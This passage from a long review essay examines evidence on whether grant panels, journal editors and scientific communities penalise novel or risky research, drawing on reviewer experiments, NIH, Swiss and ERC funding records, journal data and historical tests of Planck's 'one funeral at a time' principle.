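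The penalty also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. The simple correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, which implies a loss of about 0.3 points over the whole range of novelty. The loss reaches 2.7 points after adjusting for the applicant's publications and citations, the proposal's length, the number of references and figures, the topic and other factors. Some of these adjustments are sensible. For example, proposals with more subject headings tended to score higher, which could hide a penalty for new combinations. But because the adjustments make the effect so much larger, the conclusion depends on having chosen the right ones.

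*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, gave a smaller estimate. It used all 2,130 pairs and made fewer adjustments. Each standard deviation of novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points, which would drop it by 4.5 percentile ranks on average, or about seven places out of 150. The published estimate works out to almost 0.8 points per standard deviation, about three times as much.

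The two versions also differ on mildly novel proposals. In the 2012 version, the penalty rose almost linearly with novelty, slightly more steeply at high levels, and only the published version found an inverted U. Both found that reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, but the evidence that they rewarded a little novelty is much weaker.

### Worse proposals or unfair scores?

Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, because nobody can make a research proposal more novel without changing anything else about it. They therefore could not rule out that some or all of the penalty for novelty is a rational discount.

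Reviewers had also rated how feasible each proposal was. In the 2012 analysis, Boudreau and colleagues found that these ratings accounted for 23% of the novelty penalty. If the reviewers judged feasibility correctly, that part of the penalty was reasonable. The other 77% could still be either a mistake or a fair response to some other weakness. (Timidity about what the funder wanted is a less likely explanation, because the organisers had openly encouraged "out of the box" ideas.)

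A better review form might separate these possibilities. *Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) registered a field experiment with 133 proposals, each going to four reviewers. Three use the funder's ordinary form. The other lists the project's possible outcomes, rates the value of each from 0 to 10 and gives each a probability before filling in the ordinary form. The project's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a project with a 20% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70% chance of another worth 4 would have an expected value of 4.8. If reviewers give a project a high expected value but a low ordinary score, they are probably marking it down for risk itself.

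The design has two weaknesses. The last reviewer to enter the experiment gets the new form, and people who reply late may differ from those who reply early. Reviewers who list more outcomes will tend to produce higher totals, even if they don't think the project is any better.

Changing the form may be more promising than looking for reviewers who tolerate more risk. In the mock reviews used in *Peer review*, reviewers' tolerance for risk did not predict their scores, although their general leniency did.

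### Testing for noise and self-interest

Random error alone cannot explain why distant reviewers gave higher scores without a wider spread. A general dislike of uncertainty cannot explain the higher scores either, because distant reviewers presumably felt less certain, which would have lowered their scores.

Scores rose steadily with the distance between the reviewer's own work and the work under review, without a jump among the closest pairings, where self-interest should have had its strongest effect. Almost every reviewer showed this tendency, and it did not differ detectably with seniority or gender. It is unlikely that 142 people from different fields all had the same private reason to mark down work close to their own.

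Another test was less convincing. Reviewers who want to protect an established approach should be especially hard on novel proposals that are close to their own work. The researchers found no significant sign of this, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a strong effect in either direction. The tests support bounded rationality as the explanation for the effect of distance, but they leave more room for other explanations of the novelty penalty.

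### When reviewers see each other's scores

The medical school's reviewers worked alone, but many panels let members compare opinions before settling on a score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of this in two real competitions, one for computational approaches to health problems and one for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. 369 reviewers assessed 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most of them saw an invented range of scores, such as "2–5", presented as coming from other reviewers. Reviewers could then change their own score.

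Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points, compared with reviewers who saw similar scores. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45 points. Lane and colleagues call this difference a negativity bias.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because reviewers who gave a proposal the top score could only be shown lower scores, and those who gave the bottom score could only be shown higher ones. The full results therefore partly compare reviewers who liked a proposal with reviewers who didn't. Reviewers whose first score was in the middle could have seen either, and they changed their scores by −0.63 after seeing lower scores and +0.56 after seeing higher ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Further adjustments widen this gap to between 0.16 and 0.40 points, so there may well be a negativity bias, but its size is uncertain.

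Comments from the microbiome competition show how reviewers justified changing their scores. One reviewer had given a proposal 5 out of 9, then lowered the score to 3 after seeing other reviewers' scores of 1–3. The reviewer now objected that the applicants had not explained how they would deal with a confounding factor, and that the clinical benefit would be minimal. About 85% of comments written after seeing lower scores discussed the proposal's merits or faults, compared with 74% of those written after seeing higher scores. Many of the remaining comments said only that the reviewer was confident or agreed with the others. Reviewers therefore seem more likely to look again for flaws after seeing low scores than to look again for strengths after seeing high ones.

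Suppose four reviewers give a novel proposal 8, 8, 2 and 2, and another proposal 5, 5, 5 and 5. Both average 5. If the two enthusiasts each lower their scores by 0.76 and the two sceptics each raise theirs by 0.45, the novel proposal's average falls to about 4.85, while the other stays at 5. That loss is small but would decide a close contest.

This harms novel projects only if they divide reviewers more than other projects do. The people who rated *Shark Tank* pitches disagreed more about the novel ones, but the endocrine reviewers did not. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky or novel their proposals were, and they acknowledge that they inferred the effect on conservatism. The inference is plausible for proposals with both large strengths and obvious weaknesses.

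Sharing scores changed which proposals would win. The researchers looked separately at cases in which the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. In these cases, reviewers lowered 40 scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged, and four in ten winning proposals would have lost their place. The imbalance between 40 and 14 may exaggerate the negativity bias, because in the microbiome competition as a whole, reviewers were shown scores lower than their own about twice as often as higher ones.

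### What an average throws away

Carson and colleagues asked whether scientists choosing which projects to fund would treat two projects with the same average review score as equal. A funder who looks only at averages would, even if one project scored 5, 5 and 5 and the other 9, 5 and 1.

Researchers recruited 313 biomedical scientists who had held NIH grants and asked them to act as the official who chooses what to fund. Each scientist ranked four projects at a time. The titles and summaries came from real grants, but the researchers made up the 30 reviewer scores shown with each project, along with their average and a measure of their spread, so they could vary the average and the disagreement separately.

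The scientists cared most about the average, but they also preferred projects that divided the reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. Their ranking therefore roughly followed

$$\text{priority} = \text{average} + 0.1 \times \text{variance},$$

on a scale where 9 is the best score. One project in the study had an average of 6.3 and a variance of 9.5, which gives it a priority of 7.25. Another had an average of 6.5 and a variance of 2.3, for a priority of 6.73. A funder who went by the average would choose the second, and the scientists would typically choose the first.

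The scientists modestly preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about. Raising a project's average score by one standard deviation increased its chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points, while the same increase in the variance of its scores added only 1.8 points. When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to several sets of project scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed. About 10% changed when they used the preferences of scientists who worked closer to the project's subject, because those scientists liked disagreement more. Scientists far from the subject hardly cared about disagreement.

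Close experts are harsher when they score a proposal themselves, but more willing to back one that other reviewers disagree about. These results are compatible because someone who knows a field well can see more flaws in a proposal and also know that good ideas in the field often cause disagreement.

The scientists choosing between projects gave low and high scores about equal weight. Replacing a 5 with a 1 hurt a project about as much as replacing it with a 9 helped. Lane and colleagues found a stronger response to low scores, perhaps because their reviewers, unlike these scientists, had already committed to a score and worried that they had missed something.

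In a second experiment, 250 other scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then learned that they could fund only three. They tended to drop a project that its reviewers had disagreed about. When the budget grew to five projects instead, they showed no particular preference for adding one of these. A temporary cut could therefore remove unusual projects that a later increase would not bring back.

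These experiments don't show that divisive projects turn out better. The scores were invented, so the disagreement contained no information about the real research, and showing its size next to the average may have suggested to participants that they should use it. Only about 9% of the scientists contacted completed either experiment. Participants were also choosing projects for disagreement rather than novelty, and reviewers can disagree about a badly written proposal too.

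If experienced scientists think that disagreement among reviewers is informative, a funder that keeps only the average score discards information its own reviewers would use. The average shows how much they liked a project overall, but not that some of them thought it outstanding.

Simply adding a bonus for variance would be a poor remedy, because a lower score could raise a project's priority. Suppose nine reviewers give a project 9 and the tenth gives it 3. By the formula above, its priority is about 8.72. If the tenth reviewer gives it 1 instead, the average falls, but the variance rises enough to lift the priority to 8.78. The scientists did not reason like this, since they generally favored projects with fewer low scores. Carson and colleagues suggest the simpler approximation of using variance only to break ties. In one set of scores they examined, five projects averaged 7, but their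 variances ranged from 0.7 to 4.7.

A funder who wants to use disagreement in this way should record the scores before reviewers compare notes, because some of the disagreement disappears by the time a panel finishes its discussion. In the cases where the invented scores matched the real ones, Lane and colleagues found that the standard deviation of reviewers' scores fell from 2.18 to 1.92 in one competition and from 1.14 to 0.95 in the other.

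## Records of real funding and publishing decisions

Records of real funding and publishing decisions show how people judge new work when much more is at stake than the $2,500 awarded in the medical school's competition. A laboratory may close without an R01 grant from the NIH, and a researcher may get a job because of a paper in a leading journal. But researchers who study these records usually lack some or all of the rejected work. They also rarely see the proposals, so they estimate novelty from applicants' published papers.

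### Risk and novelty at the NIH

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied whether scientists who already held an R01 grant got it renewed. They covered 103,164 grant cycles that began between 1980 and 2015. A cycle is the few years of funding that follow one competitive review. The NIH renewed 45% of the cycles.

The analysis uses four measures of a project's risk, because no single number captures it, and all four are based on the papers that the grant produced. The table gives the gap in renewal rates between the safest and riskiest tenths of grants, in percentage points. For disruption, the tenths are of all papers in PubMed. The last column adds adjustments for how much the scientist published and in which journals.

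| Sign of risk | What it measures | Gap | Gap after adjusting for publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Distance between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work but not its sources | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Share of topic combinations new to this scientist | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | Share of topic combinations that other grant holders in the same area did not propose | 4.0 | 3.0 |

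It's debatable whether the adjusted or unadjusted column is better. A panel can fairly hold a thin publication record against a scientist, which is a reason to adjust for it. But a scientist may have a thin record because a risky project failed, so the adjustment may remove part of the penalty for risk. The result for pivoting is the most robust, since the gap grows after the adjustment. Scientists who had won funding for a proposed change of direction faced about the same penalty as those who had not.

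Most of the disruption gap comes from the least disruptive grants, which had a renewal rate 8.9 points above the middle group's. The rate for the most disruptive grants was only 2.2 points below the middle group's. NIH panels seem to have rewarded work that consolidated existing knowledge more than they punished work that upset it.

The NIH renewed more novel grants more often, whereas it renewed riskier ones less often. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty as the share of a grant's topic combinations that had first appeared anywhere in PubMed within the previous three years. The reward for novelty was about as large as the penalty for risk, and accounting for novelty barely changed that penalty. Novelty and risk were only weakly correlated in these data, at between −0.07 and 0.32 depending on the measure of risk. A scientist can pivot into a crowded field without doing anything new to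 science, and someone who used pivoting as a stand-in for novelty would have concluded that the NIH dislikes new ideas.

A combination still counts as novel by this measure if another laboratory introduced it two years ago and dozens have since taken it up. Some of the reward may therefore have gone to fashionable work, although the result also held with a one-year limit. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that a cautious agency may favour "safe" novelty, meaning projects that look innovative but are not very likely to fail.

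### Why it matters that only winners are in the data

Every grant in the NIH study had already been funded once. If panels rejected the riskiest proposals at that stage, the remaining grants are less risky than the original pool of proposals, so Azoulay and Greenblatt regard their estimates as a lower bound on the penalty for risk.

The same selection could make novelty look better than it would in the full pool. Suppose novel and familiar proposals are both spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and the first panel funds familiar ones above 80 but novel ones only above 90. The funded familiar projects then average 90 and the funded novel ones 95. An unbiased later panel would renew the novel ones more often because they are better on average. So the higher renewal rate for novel projects is compatible with a bias against novelty when scientists first apply. Checking this would require the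 unfunded applications, which the NIH does not normally release.

Is the penalty for risk too large? Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think so. On two of the four measures, pivoting and standing out, the penalty was steeper for more novel grants. They argue that reviewers should tolerate more risk there, because they know least about how valuable a success would be. Patents also cited the papers from renewed risky grants more often than those from renewed safe ones, as one would expect if risky projects had to clear a higher bar. (On the extreme-outcomes measure, this reverses after adjusting for earlier publications.)

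The patent result is weaker than it looks. If the panel held both kinds of project to the same bar but the risky ones varied more, more of the risky winners would be far above the bar, so their average would be higher. A better test would compare projects that only just got renewed.

### Applicants with novel track records

Two European studies include applications that failed. Neither has the text of the proposals, so both measure novelty by the applicant's earlier papers. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, examined 255 applications from 2008 to 2012 to Sinergia, a Swiss programme for collaborative breakthrough research. They classed a scientist as novel if one of the scientist's papers from the previous three years cited two journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and if at least 20 later papers repeated the combination.

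Applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale. Their chance of funding was 31 percentage points lower, after adjustment for the applicants' publications, field, funding history and other factors. The published percentages imply that only about 35 applications had such a leader. About 10 of these (29%) were funded, compared with 47% of the rest, an unadjusted gap of about 19 points. With so few cases, the size of the penalty is very uncertain.

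The penalty was clear only when novel scientists made up more than two thirds of a team. Novel scientists were also about 15% more likely than others to apply, so the prospect of rejection doesn't seem to have deterred them. In Research Professional News, Ayoubi and Pezzoni acknowledge that they have not shown whether the panels' decisions were justified. They add that the Swiss funder has since made Sinergia's novelty requirements more explicit to applicants and reviewers.

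The European Research Council (ERC) took "high risk/high gain" as its motto when the European Union founded it in 2007. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, analysed 8,717 applications from its first seven years. Applicants who had published at least one paper in the most novel 1% of its field in the previous five years were less likely to win a grant. This held even among applicants who also had a paper in the most cited 1%, and the penalty was larger for people early in their careers. One panel member advised in an interview, "Don't be fooled by the ERC adage 'high risk, high gain'," and added that research must be innovative but applicants should not forget feasibility.

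Some early-career applicants who reached the second stage of review but narrowly missed out on funding went on to do less novel work. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these scientists had learned that funders don't reward risk. When Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) published the study in a journal, they changed "risky research" in the title to "novel research", which fits better because they measured novelty.

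### Editors like novelty more than reviewers do

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) studied how journals judge finished work, using records on 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They scored a manuscript's novelty by the rarest pairings of journals in its reference list and its conventionality by the typical pairing, so a manuscript could score high on both.

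The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, a substantial advantage given the average acceptance rate of 32%. Conventionality gave a much larger advantage, of 19.9 points. Manuscripts generally did best if they made a few unusual connections within otherwise ordinary references. The exception was *Cell*, which favoured less conventional manuscripts.

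Most of the advantage for novel manuscripts came from editors rather than reviewers. When editors decided which manuscripts to send out for review, they chose the most novel fifth 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth (14.5 points at *Cell*). The outside reviewers showed no clear preference overall, though those at the physics journals were 5.8 points more likely to recommend the most novel fifth. Reviewers did not disagree more about novel manuscripts than about others. After review, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7.0 points more often when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic (18.1 points at *Cell*).

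Bloom (2014), then executive editor of *The BMJ*, explains in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that reviewers check whether a study is sound, while editors pick work that will interest their readers. A reviewer can do this job well while being neutral about novelty, but an editor who wants readers has a reason to seek it out. Editors also make most of the rejections at elite journals. At *Science*, they reject about 80% of submissions before any reviewer sees them, according to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals*.

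The advantage for novelty may be smaller than it appears, because Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually measure a manuscript's novelty only if some journal eventually published it. Their data lack about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 conventional and 1,000 novel manuscripts and accepts 200 of each. If researchers can trace 480 of the rejected conventional manuscripts but only 320 of the rejected novel ones, the acceptance rates will appear to be 29% and 38%, although both are actually 20%. This distortion would arise if rejected novel manuscripts are harder to publish elsewhere, which nobody has established. Teplitskiy and colleagues found the same preference among *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscript. That addresses the worry that papers change during review, but those manuscripts had all eventually been published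 too.

### The fourteen papers that got away

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *The BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the accepted papers received more citations on average than the rejected ones. Among the rejected papers, those sent to reviewers were cited more than those that editors rejected without review. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review. Siler and colleagues took this as a sign that gatekeepers have trouble with exceptional or unconventional work.

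The journals' rejection of all 14 top papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because random selection may have done no better. The journals accepted only 62 (7.6%) of the 819 papers that were eventually published. If they had picked those 62 at random, the chance of missing all of the top 14 would still have been about one in three. Editors rejected over 70% of all submissions without review, so about 10 of the 14 would have been rejected this way by chance, close to the actual 12.

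The researchers did not compare how novel the papers were, either. A highly cited paper can describe an unusually useful method or report a large trial of a familiar drug. Bloom also points out that *The BMJ* selects for things like the effect on clinical practice rather than predicted citations, so some of these rejections may have been correct by the journal's own standards. Editors elsewhere may be better at judging future impact. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that journals were better at distinguishing manuscripts with high future impact before review than after it.

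### Credit that comes late and from other fields

Both European grant studies took their approach to novelty from *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017), which followed 661,643 papers from 2001 over 15 years. Wang and colleagues counted the pairs of journals in each paper's references that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant areas. About 89% of papers had no such pair. They called a paper highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its subject on this measure.

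Highly novel papers were more likely than papers with no new pairs to be cited either very often or very rarely. Their odds of landing in the most cited tenth were 18% higher, and their odds of landing in the least cited tenth were 15% higher. Their odds of reaching the most cited 1% were 57% higher, which raises a chance of about 1% to only about 1.6%.

Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds than ordinary papers of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields, but no detectable advantage in their own field. When citations were counted for only the first two years or so, highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary papers to be in the top 1%. From the fourth year onwards, they were more likely to be. Within their own field, they lagged for seven years.

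Wang and colleagues give the example of a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a tissue slicer inside an electron microscope to photograph a block of brain tissue layer by layer. Other scientists now use the method to trace the connections between neurons. The paper did not enter the top 1% of citations in biology until 2012.

Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its articles receive in the first two years after publication. Editors who want to raise it therefore have a reason to avoid papers whose citations will come later, though Wang and colleagues did not observe editors' decisions.

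All this makes citations a poor yardstick for novel work, in several ways:

- A panel that counts recent citations will mark down a novel scientist even if nobody on it dislikes novelty. Early-career applicants suffer most, because all their papers are recent. This could explain some of the ERC's penalty, since its busy panels may fall back on journal names and citation counts in the first round.
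- A researcher who checks a panel's decisions against two-year citations will tend to conclude that the panel was right to reject novel work.
- Citations from a single field miss much of the credit, and an average hides the few large successes that a funder may be looking for.
- Projects that fail completely often produce no paper. And if journals hold novel papers to a higher standard, the ones that get through will be unusually good. Both make the long-run rewards of novelty look larger than they are.

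The delay may also depend on what counts as novel. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured rare pairings, including but not limited to unprecedented ones. They found that novel papers had slightly more citations after one year. In a smaller sample, novel papers had fewer citations after five years, although that result varied with the adjustments used.

### Why do the records disagree?

| Study | What people judged | Measure | Who decided | Result |
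|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Plans for more work, plus results so far | Risk and novelty of the grant's papers | NIH panels | Risk penalised, novelty rewarded |
| Ayoubi and colleagues | Proposals | Novelty of applicants' past papers | Outside reviewers and a committee | Novelty penalised |
| Veugelers and colleagues | Proposals | Novelty of applicants' past papers | ERC panels | Novelty penalised |
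| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Finished papers | Novelty of the paper | Editors, advised by reviewers | Novelty rewarded, mostly by editors |
| Siler, Lee and Bero | Finished papers | Neither; later citations | Mostly editors | Top papers rejected |
| Wang and colleagues | Published papers | Novelty of the paper | Journals, then citing scientists | Lower-impact journals, late credit |

The difference between risk and novelty explains the mixed result at the NIH, but not why Swiss panels penalised novelty while journals rewarded it, because the Swiss and journal studies both measured novelty.

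The stage of the work is a more likely explanation. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which unbiased reviewers reject surprising proposals but welcome surprising papers. Suppose a reviewer gives a surprising hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and a familiar one an 80% chance. The surprising proposal looks like a poor bet. Then suppose both teams get results that are 50 times as likely if their hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the surprising hypothesis rises to 85% and the familiar one to 99.5%. The surprising paper raises the reviewer's estimate by 75 percentage points and the familiar one by about 20, so a reviewer who values learning something will prefer the surprising paper. The reviewer applies the same standards at both stages, but a proposal has no results that could change the reviewer's estimate.

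This explanation fits most of the table. Panels that saw only proposals penalised novelty, while journals that saw results did not. NIH renewal panels, which saw a plan and several years of results, rewarded it. Who the judges were explains less. Manuscript reviewers are working scientists much like those on grant panels, yet they showed no dislike of novelty, although editors liked it more than they did.

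Wang and colleagues' finding that very novel papers tended to appear in lower-impact journals fits this pattern less well, since those papers were also finished when journals judged them. Researchers may choose to submit their very novel papers to lower-impact journals. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared manuscripts submitted to the same journal, so their data can't show which papers researchers chose not to submit there.

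The studies differ in more than the stage of the work. The European studies measured the novelty of people, while the journal study measured the novelty of manuscripts. A panel might dislike scattered careers without disliking new ideas. This is unlikely to explain all of the findings, because the medical school's reviewers didn't know who the applicants were and still gave the most novel proposals lower scores.

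The degree of novelty is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The ERC study singled out applicants with a paper in the most novel 1%, whereas Teplitskiy and colleagues compared manuscripts divided into fifths by novelty. If people enjoy moderate novelty and resist extreme novelty, as Berlyne's curve predicts, both results could be right whether reviewers were judging proposals or manuscripts. The journal data contain 27,323 manuscripts, so the most novel 1% would be about 270, enough for a rough check. Properly separating the effect of stage from that of degree would require following the same projects from proposal to manuscript, including the rejected ones, and measuring novelty from the text both times.

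## Historical studies of resistance to new theories

Historians can follow a theory for decades after its first rejection, and by now they usually know whether it was right. The best-known account of how scientists receive new theories is in *Scientific Autobiography* by Max Planck, the physicist whose work in 1900 began quantum theory. Planck wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die and "a new generation grows up that is familiar ...", rather than by convincing those opponents. People now often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". In the German original, which Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints beside the translation, Planck wrote that new truths do not *usually* win by persuasion, but the English version omits "usually".

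Planck's principle holds that older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do, and that fields change more because new scientists replace old ones than because anyone changes their mind. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if scientists of every age were equally stubborn, age would not predict who accepts a theory, but the theory would still gain acceptance only as newcomers entered the field.

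### Do older scientists resist more?

Other scientists had put their hopes in the young before Planck. Nintil's *Age and science* quotes Antoine Lavoisier, whose oxygen chemistry replaced the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and Charles Darwin, who hoped "young and rising naturalists" would give his theory a fair hearing.

In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Darwin's expectation on British scientists of his time. The scientists who still rejected evolution after 1869, ten years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it, but they were a small minority. Among the scientists who had accepted evolution by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Beth Walker revisited the question in 1995. According to Fischer's *Max Planck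 on innovation and age*, they tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether the scientists accepted evolution.

Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, studied a more recent case, the use of economic theory and statistics in economic history. Many traditional historians disliked this approach, known as cliometrics. Diamond classified 117 economic historians as cliometricians or not. Younger people were more likely to be cliometricians, but year of birth explained less than 10% of the variance in acceptance.

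An effect of that size can still be noticeable. Suppose half of a profession accepts a theory and half rejects it, and that ages in the profession have a standard deviation of 12 years. If age explains 10% of the variance, the average ages of the two halves differ by

$$2 \times 12 \times \sqrt{0.10} \approx 7.6 \text{ years}.$$

Anyone at a conference might notice such a gap and conclude that Planck was right. But someone who used age to guess each person's opinion would be right only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (Diamond used a slightly different measure of explained variance, so the comparison is approximate.)

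These studies are hard to do. Diamond also tried to test the principle on marginal utility theory, which economists developed around 1871, using an existing list of people who had accepted it. They were between 4 and 34 years old in 1871, so the list contained no older economists to compare them with.

The first geologists to accept that continents move were older than their colleagues. Peter Messeri's 1988 study followed 96 North American earth scientists as the profession came to accept the theory. Those who adopted it by 1963, when most geologists still thought it absurd, had been in the profession 19 years longer on average than those who had not. The gap narrowed from 1966, as the evidence became convincing, and then reversed. Messeri suggests that backing an unpopular theory can damage a career, and senior scientists are better able to withstand the damage. Once a theory is respectable,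 younger scientists can adopt it safely, and they do so faster than their seniors. Similarly, Lavoisier's first converts among French chemists were middle-aged men with close ties to him, and younger chemists took the lead only after 1785.

This may also explain a result that supports Planck's view. Diverse, a magazine about American higher education, reports that Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that early-career scientists were more likely to use them. Trying out a new term rarely puts anyone's reputation at risk, and it differs from accepting a theory that contradicts one's own work.

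Overall, the evidence for the first claim is weak. Wray's *How does a new theory come to be accepted?* (2011) reviews evidence against similar ideas about young and old scientists from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who popularised the term "paradigm shift". A scientist's standing in the field and the risk of speaking up seem to matter at least as much as age.

### How much can funerals explain?

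If scientific careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of a field leaves each year. If every newcomer accepts a new theory and nobody else changes their mind, half the field will accept it after 20 years.

Geologists changed their views much faster. The physicist Trefil writes that they gave up the idea of a fixed Earth in less than five years once data from the ocean floor came in. Retirement and death could have replaced only about an eighth of the profession in that time, so most of the change must have come from persuasion. The cognitive scientist Mercier makes the same argument about Lavoisier and Darwin, and concludes that most scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. Even Planck's own experience is a poor example of the principle. Messeri points out that the dispute behind the remark, over the second law of thermodynamics, lasted little more than ten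 years. One of Planck's main opponents was only five years older than him, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win the argument, was 14 years older.

How long Darwin's theory took to gain acceptance depends partly on what counts as acceptance. Many of his contemporaries agreed that species evolve but not that natural selection is the main cause. Biologists broadly accepted natural selection only in the 1930s and 1940s, when almost everyone who had been an adult when *On the Origin of Species* was published in 1859 was dead.

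### What happens when a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the second claim on everyday biomedical research. They suspected that scientists cannot ignore a true revolution for long, but that a powerful figure may have more influence over the ordinary competition between ideas. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. The median age at death was 61, and 41% died suddenly.

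For each paper that a star's laboratory had published in the star's last five years, the researchers used PubMed's "related articles" function to collect other papers on the same narrow subject. This gave them 3,076 small subfields, averaging about 76 papers each when the star died. They then matched the original papers with papers by living stars from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. The two stars also had to be within five years of each other in age. The related articles for the matching papers formed 31,142 control subfields.

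Leaving out some adjustments, they estimated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{output after} \,/\, \text{output before, where the star died}}{\text{output after} \,/\, \text{output before, in the controls}} - 1.$$

When Azoulay and colleagues write that outsiders' contributions surge after a star's death, they mean a surge relative to the controls. Suppose that people who never worked with the star published 10 papers a year in a subfield before the death and 9 afterwards, while the number in the controls fell from 10 to 8.3. The effect would be about +8%, even though output fell. The real subfields also tended to peak about two years before the death and then shrink.

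After the death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors wrote only about 11% of the papers, so a subfield with 100 papers would lose about two and gain about eight. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and hardly any came from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on other literature. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that did cite such work did not rise. The number of papers that later ranked among the most cited 1% of their year rose by 38%, and the number of poorly cited papers did not rise.

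Few of the stars could have kept outsiders away by rejecting their grant applications or papers themselves, since only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before death and another three edited a journal. But outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, compared with a statistically insignificant 4% for the others. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the prospect of challenging a leading figure deters outsiders. The star's collaborators may also keep outsiders out after the death. Among the more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by 14% where few or none of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, and did not detectably rise where more of them had. These comparisons are only correlations, because the groups of subfields may differ in other ways.

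If outsiders stay away because they expect a hostile reception, part of the novelty penalty never appears in reviewers' scores. But they might also sensibly avoid a subfield because its leader is already doing the best work there. The data on deaths can't distinguish the two motives. The newcomers did not publish more in total but moved from other subjects, and nobody knows what those subjects lost.

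These findings support only part of what Planck wrote. New people did change the subfields, but they were not necessarily young, and on the whole their papers did not overturn earlier work. Most of the effect came from the deaths of stars who died relatively early, and for older stars it was small and uncertain. If old age made scientists obstructive, the deaths of the oldest stars should have had the largest effect.

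### The case for stubbornness

Azoulay and colleagues decline to recommend any policy, partly because gatekeeping may help a young field build on shared assumptions and methods. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn quotes Planck but makes a broader case that resistance can also be useful. Scientists who trust their theory keep working out its details instead of dropping it at every discrepancy, so they find out exactly where it breaks down and which discrepancies matter.

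In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the orbit predicted by Newton's laws. Some assumed the laws were right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit too, and astronomers spent decades looking for another unseen planet that does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. Keeping Newton's laws worked for Uranus but not for Mercury, and astronomers had no good way to tell in advance.

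Kuhn cared more about how communities judge new theories than about how individuals do. Nye explains in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views* that Kuhn wanted to emphasise the collective process by which scientists recognise an innovation. On that view, a field can adopt a new theory even if some members never accept it, as long as others are free to do so.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi defended scientific authority despite having suffered from it. Around 1914 he proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. Leading scientists rejected it because it seemed to conflict with the prevailing view of the forces between atoms, and it took decades to gain acceptance. In 1963 Polanyi argued in *Science* that such mistakes are worth tolerating, because journals and universities would be overwhelmed by nonsense if they didn't reject most claims that contradict accepted knowledge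 without fully examining each one. His argument for having some filter is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the existing filter is about as strict as it should be.

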